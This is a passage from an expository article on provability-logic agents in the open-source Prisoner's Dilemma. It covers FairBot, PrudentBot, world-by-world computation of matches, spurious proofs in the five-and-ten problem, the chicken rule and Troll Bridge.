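Conversely, if φ is false at world n or any later world, PA+n does not prove it. Two FairBots cooperate at every world, so PA proves that they cooperate. FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 on but not at world 0, so PA+1 proves that it defects and PA does not. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* never tried its FairBot against DefectBot, so this need for a consistency assumption came as a surprise, as its author wrote in a later comment. Proving either move in FairBot's match with CupodBot also requires PA+1. Proving that WaitFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot requires PA+2.

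Every match between modal agents settles at some world n, so some PA+n proves each agent's final move. If PA is sound, these theories are too, so the final moves are the moves the agents actually make.

The early worlds describe situations that PA cannot rule out. At world 0, □⊥ is true, so PA is inconsistent there. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. More generally, the first inconsistent theory in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2, ... is PA+n at world n. In reality, all of these theories are consistent, so no numbered world matches the real one. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 because an inconsistent PA proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates.

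### Agents that consult simpler agents

If X consults a simpler agent A, we must compute the row of Y's moves against A before we can compute the match between X and Y. This recursion ends because each step replaces an agent with one of lower rank.

```
outcome(X, Y):
    N = number of distinct boxed formulas in all the equations involved
    x, y = rows(X, Y, N)
    return x[N], y[N]

rows(X, Y, N):
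    for each agent A on X's list:
        row of [Y(A) = C] = second result of rows(A, Y, N)
    for each agent B on Y's list:
        row of [X(B) = C] = first result of rows(X, B, N)
    for n = 0, 1, ..., N:
        x[n] = value(X's formula, n)    # reads y only below n
        y[n] = value(Y's formula, n)    # reads x only below n
    return x, y

value(φ, n):
    if φ is ⊤ or ⊥:      return φ
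    if φ is a variable:  return entry n of its row
    if φ is □ψ:          return whether value(ψ, m) is true for all m < n
    otherwise:           combine the values of φ's parts at world n
```

N counts the boxed formulas in both the main match and the subsidiary matches, so the truth values in every row stop changing by world N. The function returns C for true and D for false.

JustBot is an example of the recursion. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, so computing its match with CupodBot requires CupodBot's row against FairBot, which is in the earlier table.

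| Moves | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CupodBot against FairBot | D | C | C |
| JustBot against CupodBot | C | D | D |
| CupodBot against JustBot | D | C | C |

JustBot's move is the box of the first row, which is CupodBot's move against FairBot. CupodBot defected at world 0, so the box is false at world 1 and JustBot defects, as FairBot does.

The recursion has to pass on the whole row of the subsidiary match, because the final move alone can give the wrong result. Against CupodBot, JustBot cooperates only if PA proves that CupodBot cooperates with FairBot. CupodBot does in the end cooperate with FairBot, but its defection at world 0 shows that PA has no such proof. If the recursion passed on only the final move, JustBot's formula would become □⊤, and JustBot would appear to cooperate.

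### Software for modal agents

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, built a program that computes what two modal agents do against each other. Barasz and colleagues used it to check the paper's results and made the code public.

*A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The program was still fast enough for all the paper's examples. Computing a match is easier than the general problem because every variable in a match has an equation that fixes its value, while formulas in general may contain variables without one. For a match with b boxed formulas, the table needs at most b + 1 rows.

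Two researchers later extended the program to agents that choose among several actions by proving what each action leads to. They tried it on a problem in which a predictor searches for proofs about the agent, and the result contradicted a theorem they thought they had proved on a whiteboard. They rechecked the proof and found an error. They also warned that they had written the extension quickly and could not guarantee it was correct. According to Duclaux and colleagues, a newer library, ModalAgents (Berns, 2026), formalises modal agents in Lean.

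### Agents the method does not cover

The table does not represent a program's source code, so the method does not cover CliqueBot, which is not a modal agent. One can still compute a particular match by hand. When FairBot plays CliqueBot, PA can verify that their code numbers differ, so CliqueBot's row is ⊥ and the table is the same as for FairBot against DefectBot. But this row is correct only when CliqueBot's opponent is FairBot. The method also fails for an agent that acts on whichever of two proofs comes first, because the box does not express the order of proofs.

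The table also does not apply directly to agents that limit the length of their proofs. The laws of the box allow two proofs to be joined into a longer one, which may exceed the limit even if both parts are within it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives a simple example in which the limit changes the outcome. CupodBot with no limit defects against DefectBot at every world, since PA has a short proof that DefectBot defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cannot find even this proof, so it cooperates and earns 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

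Researchers disagree about how far the results carry over to sufficiently large limits. Barasz and colleagues write that, with suitable parameters, all their theorems hold for limited versions of their agents. Critch and colleagues call this line of work highly promising but say they are unsure whether existing results in logic establish limited versions of all the modal agents. They listed the match between FairBot and CupodBot with limited searches as an open problem, though the unlimited match takes only three rows to compute. Duclaux and colleagues have since settled it for their own proof system, using an argument that does not involve worlds.

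## Choosing what the agent must prove about its opponent

The condition in an agent's code determines how the agent plays every match, so a player's only decision is which condition to write. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. This result of FairBot's condition is debatable, since FairBot earns 2 and would earn 3 by defecting.

### Is it a fault to cooperate with CooperateBot?

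Barasz and colleagues think cooperating with CooperateBot is a serious flaw. To the objection that an agent ought to repay blind trust, they reply that this treats CooperateBot too much like a person. Their example is someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect friends. The virus has a "choice" too, since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, though it is very unlikely to mutate this way. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Almost anything counts as a CooperateBot if we interpret loosely what it could have done instead.

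They would judge a virus differently if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, because it might then be possible to negotiate with it. If someone cared about viruses as much as about friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* defends cooperating with CooperateBot, saying that FairBot deserves its name because it plays fair instead of playing to win. Fairness is a reason to want different payoffs, but if the payoffs already include everything the player cares about, it is not a reason to take 2 instead of 3. A better defence is that cooperating with CooperateBot doesn't lower the player's payoff in equilibrium, where both players submit FairBot and earn 2.

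But even there, CooperateBot also earns 2 against FairBot, so a player who expects to face FairBot has no reason to avoid submitting CooperateBot, which any DefectBot can exploit.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues' improved agent adds a second check:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves [opponent(PrudentBot) = C]
       and PA+1 proves [opponent(DefectBot) = D]: return C
    else: return D
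```

The first check is FairBot's, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable if PA is sound. The second is there to catch opponents like CooperateBot, which cooperate even with DefectBot. PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from ¬□⊥, so PrudentBot (PB) is a modal agent with DefectBot (DB) on its list:

[PB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D]).

The formula ¬□⊥ is false only at world 0, so world 0 doesn't affect the second check. The check succeeds at world n if the opponent defects against DefectBot at every world from 1 to n − 1. The table gives the moves at worlds 0, 1 and 2, and the moves at all later worlds are the same as at world 2.

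| Opponent | Opponent against DefectBot | PrudentBot against opponent | Opponent against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C, C | C, C, D | C, C, C |
| DefectBot | D, D, D | C, D, D | D, D, D |
| FairBot | C, D, D | C, C, C | C, C, C |
| PrudentBot | C, D, D | C, C, C | C, C, C |

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's second check passes at world 1 because it has no worlds to cover, so PrudentBot still cooperates there. At world 2 the check covers world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the check fails and PrudentBot defects. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot therefore requires PA+2.

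FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with DefectBot only at world 0, where every box is true. The second check ignores that world, so it always succeeds against them. Only the first check then affects the outcome, so the match has the same equations as a match between two FairBots.

PrudentBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, 1 against DefectBot, and 2 against FairBot or a copy of itself. Two PrudentBots form a program equilibrium for the same reason that two FairBots do.

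### Why the second check needs a stronger theory

It would be simpler to use PA in both checks. A commenter under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* admits to writing down something closer to this version when reconstructing PrudentBot from intuition. The PA-only agent still defects against CooperateBot, but it loses its partners:

| Opponent | Opponent against DefectBot | PA-only agent against opponent | Opponent against PA-only agent |
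|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C, C | C, D, D | C, C, C |
| FairBot | C, D, D | C, D, D | C, C, D |
| A copy of itself | C, D, D | C, D, D | C, D, D |

The second check now counts world 0, where the copy cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails from world 1 on.

The same failure shows up in the proof. PrudentBot's cooperation with its copy follows in three steps:

1. PA proves that the second check succeeds.
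2. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy exactly when PA proves that it does.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates.

The PA-only agent fails at Step 1. It defects against DefectBot exactly when PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The second check therefore requires PA to prove its own consistency. In self-play the equation is p ↔ □p ∧ □¬□⊥, whose only solution is □⊥. Since □⊥ is false, the agent defects against itself.

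Raising both checks to PA+1 does not help, because the outcome depends on the gap between them. Suppose the first check uses PA+a and the second uses PA+b. The agent cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 to a, while its second check ignores worlds 0 to b − 1. The agent cooperates with its copy only if b is greater than a.

The second check can use a system more than one step stronger than the first. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger PA+n there lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without any loss of safety. One example is the FairBot that searches in PA+1 instead of PA. Against DefectBot, this FairBot cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 on, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects. It therefore fails PrudentBot's second check, and both defect. With PA+2 in the second check, the two cooperate.

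Safety is unaffected because the second check can only turn cooperation into defection. CooperateBot still fails the check for every n, although PrudentBot now starts defecting against it at world n + 1. But no n is large enough for every reasonable partner, because a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+k passes only if n is greater than k.

### Can an agent do without the third party?

DefectBot is not a player in the match, and the same commenter agreed with another that testing the opponent against it looks "hacky". A condition that mentions only the two players would be preferable, but Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent with such a condition can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

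Let X be a modal agent of rank 0, with formula φ(p), where p means that the opponent cooperates with X. X and FairBot (FB) both cooperate only if PA proves [X(FB) = C], since otherwise FairBot defects.

1. CooperateBot's move is ⊤, so X's move against CooperateBot is φ(⊤).
2. FairBot's move is □[X(FB) = C], so X's move against FairBot is φ(□[X(FB) = C]).
3. PA proves [X(FB) = C], so by the first derivability condition it proves □[X(FB) = C]. That sentence is therefore provably equivalent to ⊤.
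4. Replacing it with ⊤ in step 2 gives φ(⊤). PA proves that X makes the same move against both opponents, so X cooperates with CooperateBot.

The proof requires that X's cooperation with FairBot be provable. Without that requirement, the agent ¬□p is a counterexample. It cooperates when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates, so it defects against CooperateBot and, from world 2 on, cooperates with FairBot. But FairBot defects against it, so ¬□p earns 0.

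The result also covers conditions that mention the agent's own move, since allowing them adds no new modal agents. In the comments under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, its author proposed an agent that cooperates when PA proves two conditionals:

- if it is provable that I cooperate, you cooperate;
- if it is provable that I defect, you defect.

The author later found a seemingly fatal problem in the match with FairBot, where even a consistency assumption did not lead to cooperation. The world method confirms that this agent defects against both FairBot and CooperateBot. If the second conditional needs a proof only in PA+1, the same change that fixed PrudentBot, the agent cooperates with both. As the theorem implies, neither version distinguishes FairBot from CooperateBot.

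### Is FairBot the only agent of its kind?

Payor's rule for two players and a definition that Slepnev had posted earlier both turned out to be FairBot's rule in another form. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a forum post from 2026, therefore conjectures that FairBot is, up to equivalence in GL, the only unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself.

A commenter who had worked on the question with the AI model Claude replied that this is true of formulas with one layer of boxes and false once boxes are nested, and both claims can be checked.

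Let q mean that the opponent cooperates. With one layer of boxes, a formula can only combine □q, □¬q and □⊥. There are four cases to consider: PA proves both q and ¬q, only q, only ¬q, or neither. The formula assigns a move to each case, which gives 16 possible agents. An unexploitable agent must defect when PA proves only ¬q, or DefectBot would exploit it. It must also defect when PA proves neither, or the agent J, whose formula is □⊥, would exploit it. Two cases remain free, so there are four agents, the same four that the commenter lists:

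| Formula | Move if PA proves both | Move if PA proves only q | Against itself at worlds 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | D | D | D, D, D |
| □⊥ | C | D | C, D, D |
| □q ∧ ¬□⊥ | D | C | D, D, D |
| □q | C | C | C, C, C |

Only the last, FairBot, cooperates with itself. PA is consistent, so it never proves both, and in reality the third agent's condition holds in exactly the same cases as FairBot's. But the third agent defects at world 0, so it never finds a proof that its copy cooperates.

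With two layers of boxes, the commenter's counterexample is the agent □□q, which cooperates if it is provable that it is provable that the opponent cooperates. Call it R. If R cooperates, PA proves □q. Since PA is sound, □q is true, so PA proves q, and by soundness again q is true. R is therefore unexploitable. The table gives its matches and compares it with FairBot:

| Moves | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
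|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R against its copy | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| R against DefectBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against R | C | C | D | D | D |
| R against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | D |

R cooperates with its copy, so it has both of the required properties. It differs from FairBot at world 1 of the match with DefectBot, so the two formulas are not equivalent. The difference also affects real outcomes, since PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against R. The commenter explains that this happens because R defects against DefectBot exactly when PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot prove. The conjecture is therefore false. Adding more boxes gives further counterexamples, and the FairBot that searches in PA+1 is another.

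The post's author replied that R, though unexploitable, is not *provably* so, since PA+1 cannot prove even that R defects against DefectBot. This is correct, but FairBot is not provably unexploitable in PA+1 either. FairBot's move against J is □□⊥, so at world 1 FairBot cooperates while J defects, and PA+1 cannot rule that outcome out. Replacing J with an agent whose formula has more boxes in front of ⊥ gives the same result for every PA+n, so none of these theories proves that FairBot is unexploitable against all opponents.

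### Why no agent is best against every opponent

R also shows that PrudentBot can do worse than FairBot. FairBot and R cooperate and earn 2 each, whereas PrudentBot and R earn 1 each.

No other agent could be best against every opponent either. For any agent X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X earns at most 1 against it, and any other program earns at least 2. Admitting only modal agents would exclude this opponent, because it compares texts.

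The problem remains with TrollBot, a modal agent that cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. To earn more than 1 against TrollBot, an agent must provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so earn 0 against DefectBot instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. No agent can therefore do as well as possible against both. PrudentBot defects against both and earns 1 each time.

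Barasz and colleagues state a general version. If two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent W, then there is a third modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. Any difference in behaviour can therefore be rewarded or punished. To build the third agent, suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects, and that both moves have settled by world N. The third agent cooperates when PA+N proves that its opponent cooperates with W. If instead X defects against W and Y cooperates, the third agent looks for a proof that its opponent defects.

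A second obstacle is that a modal agent has to treat JustBot exactly as it treats FairBot, although the best reply to JustBot is to exploit it.

WaitFairBot, the family of agents whose moves repeated before they settled, presents a third obstacle. For each K, its formula is

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → p).

The first part makes WaitFairBot defect against everyone at worlds 0 to K. The second requires its opponent to cooperate with it from world K on. Barasz and colleagues claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They leave out the full proof, but the claim follows in four steps:

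1. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from world n on, and let K be at least n.
2. X's move at any world depends only on its opponent's moves at lower worlds. WaitFairBot defects against everyone up to world K, so up to that point X plays as it would against DefectBot.
3. X therefore defects at world K.
4. This makes WaitFairBot's second part false at world K + 1 and at every later world, so WaitFairBot never cooperates with X.

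For PrudentBot, n is 1, so it already fails when K = 1. A FairBot that searches in PA+2 succeeds for this K, because it ignores worlds 0 and 1 and is still cooperating when WaitFairBot starts to cooperate at world 2. A FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) can likewise cooperate with WaitFairBot for any given K. But each of these agents uses one fixed theory and fails when K is larger.

A useful weaker standard may still exist. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these agents ignore predictions about their opponents, others respond sensibly to such predictions, and nobody would expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. Barasz and colleagues could not make "good enough" precise, and *Modal combat* also lists a good definition of optimality as an open question.

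### Games with several acceptable outcomes

Mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other games have several outcomes that both players would accept. Barasz and colleagues observe that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game they play against each other into a coordination or bargaining game, and give no guidance on how to resolve it.

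Suppose two players, Row and Column, can agree on plan A or plan B. Both prefer either plan to no agreement, but Row prefers A and Column prefers B. A FairBot-like agent for Row chooses A if PA proves that Column chooses A. If not, it chooses B if PA proves that Column chooses B, and otherwise it chooses neither. Column's agent does the same but checks B first.

| World | Row's agent | Column's agent |
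|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | neither | neither |
| 3 | neither | neither |

Both agents would have accepted either plan, yet they end up without one. Everything is provable at world 0, so each agent chooses the plan it prefers. At world 1, each can prove only what the other chose at world 0, so both switch and their choices differ again. By world 2, neither agent has made the same choice at every earlier world, so all the boxes are false.

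If both agents try A first, they agree on A at every world. But then the players need a common order of preference before they submit their programs, and FairBot's advantage over CliqueBot was that it avoided such prior arrangement. Löb's theorem makes an agreement stable once both agents look for the same one, but it does not determine which one they look for.

Barasz and colleagues expect more than two players to make this harder. In their example, three agents divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority accepts the same split. Agents that reason with probabilities would face bargaining problems even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they could settle on mixtures of cooperation and defection.

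## Conditions that mention the agent's own action

The conditions in FairBot and PrudentBot suit the Prisoner's Dilemma and mention only what the opponent does. An agent for general games would work out the outcome of each of its own actions and take the best one. It could do this by searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do a, then my payoff is u", but its action would then depend on what the search finds, and Löb's theorem can yield a proof that makes its own conclusion true.

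### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Let A be the amount it takes and U its payoff, so that U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10. The agent compares the two actions by searching for a proof:

```
FiveTen():
    if PA proves [(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)]: take 5
    else: take 10
```

The condition looks harmless. If taking 10 yielded nothing, the agent would be right to take 5. Since taking 10 yields 10, one expects the search to fail. The symbol σ denotes the sentence in brackets.

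1. Reason inside PA and assume □σ. By its code, the agent takes 5.
2. Taking 5 yields 5, so the first conditional is true.
3. The agent takes only one amount, so "A = 10" is false. A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so the second conditional is true too.
4. PA has now proved □σ → σ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves σ.

The agent finds the proof and takes 5. The proof is valid in PA, and σ is true. But "if A = 10, then U = 0" is true only because the agent does not take 10, so it gives no information about what the 10 dollars are worth. A proof of such a conditional is called a *spurious proof*.

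The entry *5 and 10* on the forum LessWrong gives an informal version of the mistake. An agent that knows it always maximises money must choose between 5 and 10 dollars. It supposes that it takes the 5, infers that 5 must be more than 10, and so takes the 5.

The result also follows from a shorter argument. If the agent takes 5, σ is true, and if it takes 10, σ is false, because U is then 10. So σ is equivalent to "the agent takes 5". If p stands for that sentence, the agent's rule becomes p ↔ □p. This is the equation for FairBot playing against itself, and its only solution is ⊤. The same logic that lets two FairBots cooperate therefore makes this agent take 5 instead of 10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the same reduction, to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", and objects that such a proof is no reason to take it.

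### What the derivation uses

The derivation needs four things:

- The agent takes 5 whenever PA proves σ.
- PA can verify this from the agent's code, and can verify from the rules of the problem that taking 5 yields 5 and excludes taking 10.
- The theory that the agent searches satisfies the derivability conditions, so that Löb's theorem applies.
- The "if" in σ is the ordinary logical conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false.

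The proof does not use the last line of the code, so the agent's default action makes no difference. It also does not use the true value of the alternative. If the alternative were a million dollars instead of 10, the same four steps would prove that taking the million yields nothing.

A theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" for *every* sentence P is inconsistent. Here PA proves the implication for one sentence, σ, and the proof relies on the agent's code. This answers a commenter under *pitfalls with proofs*, a 2022 introduction to the problem, who objected that a theory able to prove such an implication must be inconsistent.

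Whether a valid proof of what an agent will do exists depends on what the agent's code would do on finding it. This answers another objection in the same comments, that an agent has no choice about obeying such a proof. FiveTen would obey, as the first step of the derivation requires.

### DIMCID

Critch and colleagues published an agent with the same fault. Its name stands for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", and its purpose is to strike first against an opponent that would exploit it:

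```
DIMCID(opponent):
    if PA proves [DIMCID(opponent) = C → opponent(DIMCID) = D]: return D
    else: return C
```

The match against CooperateBot was set as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation given as the answer. This is the natural guess because CooperateBot never defects, so the implication looks false.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Let p mean that DIMCID defects against its opponent, and let q mean that the opponent defects against DIMCID.

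1. The condition "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q. So PA proves p ↔ □(p ∨ q).
2. Since p implies p ∨ q, a proof of p yields a proof of p ∨ q. So PA proves □p → □(p ∨ q).
3. From these two lines, PA proves □p → p.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p.

The proof uses no information about q, so the opponent's code is irrelevant. If the condition has a proof, DIMCID defects. "DIMCID cooperates" is then false, which makes the condition true whatever the opponent does. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID earns 3 and its opponent 0. Duclaux and colleagues also prove the result for limited searches, provided the limit is large enough, and have checked it in Lean.

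Critch and colleagues had used a version of Löb's theorem to show that DIMCID defects against its copy and against CupodBot. The opponent also defects in both matches, so the results seemed to fit DIMCID's purpose. Critch and colleagues left DIMCID's match with FairBot open, and the new theorem settles it. DIMCID defects, so there is no proof in PA that it cooperates, and FairBot defects as well.

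### Why CIMCIC does not have the fault

CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues show that it is unexploitable, even though it looks like the same design with the moves changed. If CIMCIC cooperates, it has proved in PA that its cooperation implies the opponent's. PA is sound, so this implication is true, and since CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent does too.

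When CIMCIC finds its proof, it cooperates and makes the antecedent true, so the conditional can be true only if the opponent also cooperates. DIMCID instead defects when it finds its proof, which makes the antecedent false.

The fixed-point rule for boxed formulas, which replaces p with ⊤ inside the box, gives the same answer. In the table, p means that the agent takes the action its proof triggers, and q means that the opponent takes the action specified for it in the conditional. DIMDID is CIMCIC with cooperation and defection swapped, and the last row is DIMCID with the same swap.

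| Rule | Equation | Solution | Plays like |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC: cooperate if "I cooperate → you cooperate" | p ↔ □(p → q) | □q | FairBot |
| DIMDID: defect if "I defect → you defect" | p ↔ □(p → q) | □q | CupodBot |
| DIMCID: defect if "I cooperate → you defect" | p ↔ □(¬p → q) | ⊤ | DefectBot |
| Cooperate if "I defect → you cooperate" | p ↔ □(¬p → q) | ⊤ | CooperateBot |

So with no limit on proof length, CIMCIC follows FairBot's rule, although its condition looks weaker. Duclaux and colleagues find that versions with limited proof length make the same moves against all eight programs in their main library. An opponent that reads the source code can still treat the two differently. For example, the paper's DupocTrollBot defects only against FairBot.

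Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, though Critch and colleagues anticipate the worry that they will reach a standoff, each willing to cooperate only if the other will. Between exact copies, the condition is "if CIMCIC cooperates with its copy, CIMCIC cooperates with its copy", which is a tautology, so both searches succeed immediately. Two separately written CIMCICs cooperate by Löb's theorem, in the same way as two separately written FairBots.

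### The order in which the agent tests its conditions

There is a difficulty with repairing FiveTen by having it consider more possibilities. Suppose it tests a list of comparisons in order and acts on the first that PA proves, taking the amount with the higher stated payoff. A list of three comparisons is enough to show the difficulty.

| Comparison tested first | How PA proves it | Action |
|---|---|---|
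| 5 yields 5, and 10 yields 10 | from the rules of the problem | take 10 |
| 5 yields 5, and 10 yields 0 | by Löb's theorem | take 5 |
| 5 yields 0, and 10 yields 10 | by Löb's theorem | take 10 |

Whichever comparison the agent tests first is provable and determines its action. The third comparison is as spurious as the second, since taking 5 really yields 5, but it happens to lead the agent to take the better amount. An agent that tests the true comparison first also does well, but its programmer has then already worked out the answer.

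Order matters differently here than for an agent that acts on whichever proof has the smallest number. The agent here searches all proofs of one sentence before it turns to the next, so its rule can still be written with boxes.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) studies agents of this general kind that use updateless decision theory (UDT) and search for proofs in a simple order they know. It gives an algorithm that predicts what these agents will do. As a corollary, the only way to guarantee that an agent in this class takes the best action is to make it take any action it proves it will not take.

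### The chicken rule

The rule to take any action that one proves one will not take is known as the *chicken rule*, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other. A decision procedure with this rule looks like this:

```
ChickenAgent():
    for each action a, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves [A ≠ a]: take a
    find every pair (a, u) such that PA proves [A = a → U = u]
    take the action paired with the highest u
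```

If PA is sound, the rule never comes into effect, and its presence blocks the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem:

1. Suppose PA proved A ≠ a for some action, and let a be the first such action in the order.
2. The agent would take a, so A ≠ a would be false. A sound theory proves nothing false, so PA does not prove A ≠ a for any action.
3. Suppose PA proved two different payoffs for the same action a. The two conditionals together would give a proof of A ≠ a, which step 2 excludes. So PA proves at most one payoff for each action.

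In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves from the rules that taking 5 yields 5 and that taking 10 yields 10. By step 3 it proves no other payoffs, so the agent takes 10.

Adding the rule to FiveTen, with 5 checked before 10, has the same effect. A proof of σ would also prove that the agent does not take 10, and the agent would act on that proof under the new rule before reaching its old condition. The equation p ↔ □p becomes p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □⊥, so the agent would take 5 only if PA were inconsistent.

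A programmer can also include the rule without writing it out. Suppose an agent tests payoffs from the highest down and begins with "if A = 5, then U = 10". Taking 5 yields 5, so PA can prove this conditional only if it also proves that the agent does not take 5. If the agent finds a proof of the conditional, it takes 5. CIMCIC protects cooperation in the same way, because a proof that it defects would prove its conditional and make it cooperate.

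*pitfalls with proofs* argues that building an agent that would contradict its own theorem is not irrational, though it may seem so, because the commitment is only hypothetical. Since the agent would disobey such a proof, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to disobey one.

That answer depends on soundness, not just consistency. Let T again be PA with the false axiom □⊥, and let the agent search for proofs in T, checking 10 before 5.

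1. T proves, as before, that every search for a PA proof succeeds. Since T contains PA, T also proves this of searches in T, including the search for a proof of A ≠ 10.
2. T therefore proves that the first check makes the agent take 10, and hence that A ≠ 5.
3. T is consistent, so it does not also prove A ≠ 10. The first check in fact fails.
4. The second check finds the proof of A ≠ 5, and the agent takes 5.

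The agent reaches this result without considering the payoffs at all.

### Troll Bridge

Even in a sound theory, the rule guarantees only that PA does not refute any action. PA may still prove a conditional that is true only because the agent does not take the action it mentions. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes a problem where this happens and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade, which is worth 0, or take a bridge, which is worth 10. A troll lives under the bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which is worth −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

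An agent that takes the action with the highest provable payoff, and wades if in doubt, crosses if PA proves "if I cross, U = 10", and otherwise wades. This rule includes the chicken rule for crossing, because a proof that the agent does not cross would also prove the conditional, and the agent would then cross.

1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then PA proves that if it crosses, U = 10, and so that if it crosses, PA is consistent.
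2. PA can check the proof that the agent found, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
3. PA therefore proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge.

PA can carry out this whole argument, and therefore proves "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The numbered worlds confirm it:

| World | Is PA consistent there? | Agent | Payoff |
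|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | crosses | −10 |
| 1 | yes | wades | 0 |
| 2 | yes | wades | 0 |

The agent crosses only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the agent wades. A program that crossed without searching for proofs would reach the other side safely and earn 10.

Demski does not fault this agent for wading, because it acts only on proofs and PA cannot prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to its reason for wading. The agent should be uncertain what would happen if it crossed, but it proves that the bridge would explode, reasoning as if its crossing could make PA inconsistent.

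A commenter replied that the reasoning is sane when restated: to cross, the agent would have to prove its own consistency, and only an inconsistent agent can do that. Demski granted that the case is not obvious, but compared it to chess, where a player should judge a move by what follows from it. If the player assumes that only a bad player would make the move, and so expects to blunder afterwards, the move looks bad only because the player has already rejected it.

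Another reader pointed out that the argument depends on the agent's default action. Demski answered that an agent is already worrying if whether it acts sensibly depends on its default. He added that one can change the troll to punish crossing for whatever reason the agent's code treats as a last resort.

### Agents that weigh risks

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept a small risk. The next version of the problem shows that this one cannot. The agent assigns probability 0 to whatever its theory refutes and 1 to whatever the theory proves. It follows three rules in order:

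- If crossing has probability 0, cross.
- If wading has probability 0, wade.
- Otherwise take the action with the higher expected payoff, and wade if they are equal.

The first two rules are the chicken rule expressed in terms of probability. They also keep the expected payoffs well defined, because an expectation conditional on an event of probability 0 is undefined. If the agent crosses because of the first rule, the troll blows up the bridge. Let κ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10".

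1. Reason inside the agent's theory, and assume that κ is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of κ, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. It did not cross for the sake of the payoff.
3. It must have crossed because crossing had probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
4. So if κ is provable, κ is true. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves κ.

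The agent is now certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it wades. The argument does not depend on the size of the loss. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of safety above about one in ten million, but this agent would still refuse. Demski regards this decision as an outright mistake, whereas he faulted the purely proof-based agent only for its reasoning.

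A natural suggestion is to let the agent find out what its actions lead to by trying them, as learning agents do through random exploration. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a counterpart of spurious proofs in logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences by running a market of betting traders. A trader can bet heavily on what each action would lead to. It loses nothing, because its bets about the action the agent takes are accurate and its bets about the other action, whose condition is false, are never settled. It can then distort the agent's estimates again in the next round. If the agent sometimes picks an action at random, some of those bets are settled.

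Demski argues that exploration is related to the chicken rule, since both make the agent take actions it would otherwise rule out. The troll can therefore treat exploration as another dumb reason to cross. In a repeated game, the agent reasons that if crossing is provably bad, it crosses only when exploring or when its theory is inconsistent, and the bridge explodes in both cases. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing is bad. An agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each round, and then find the proof and stop.

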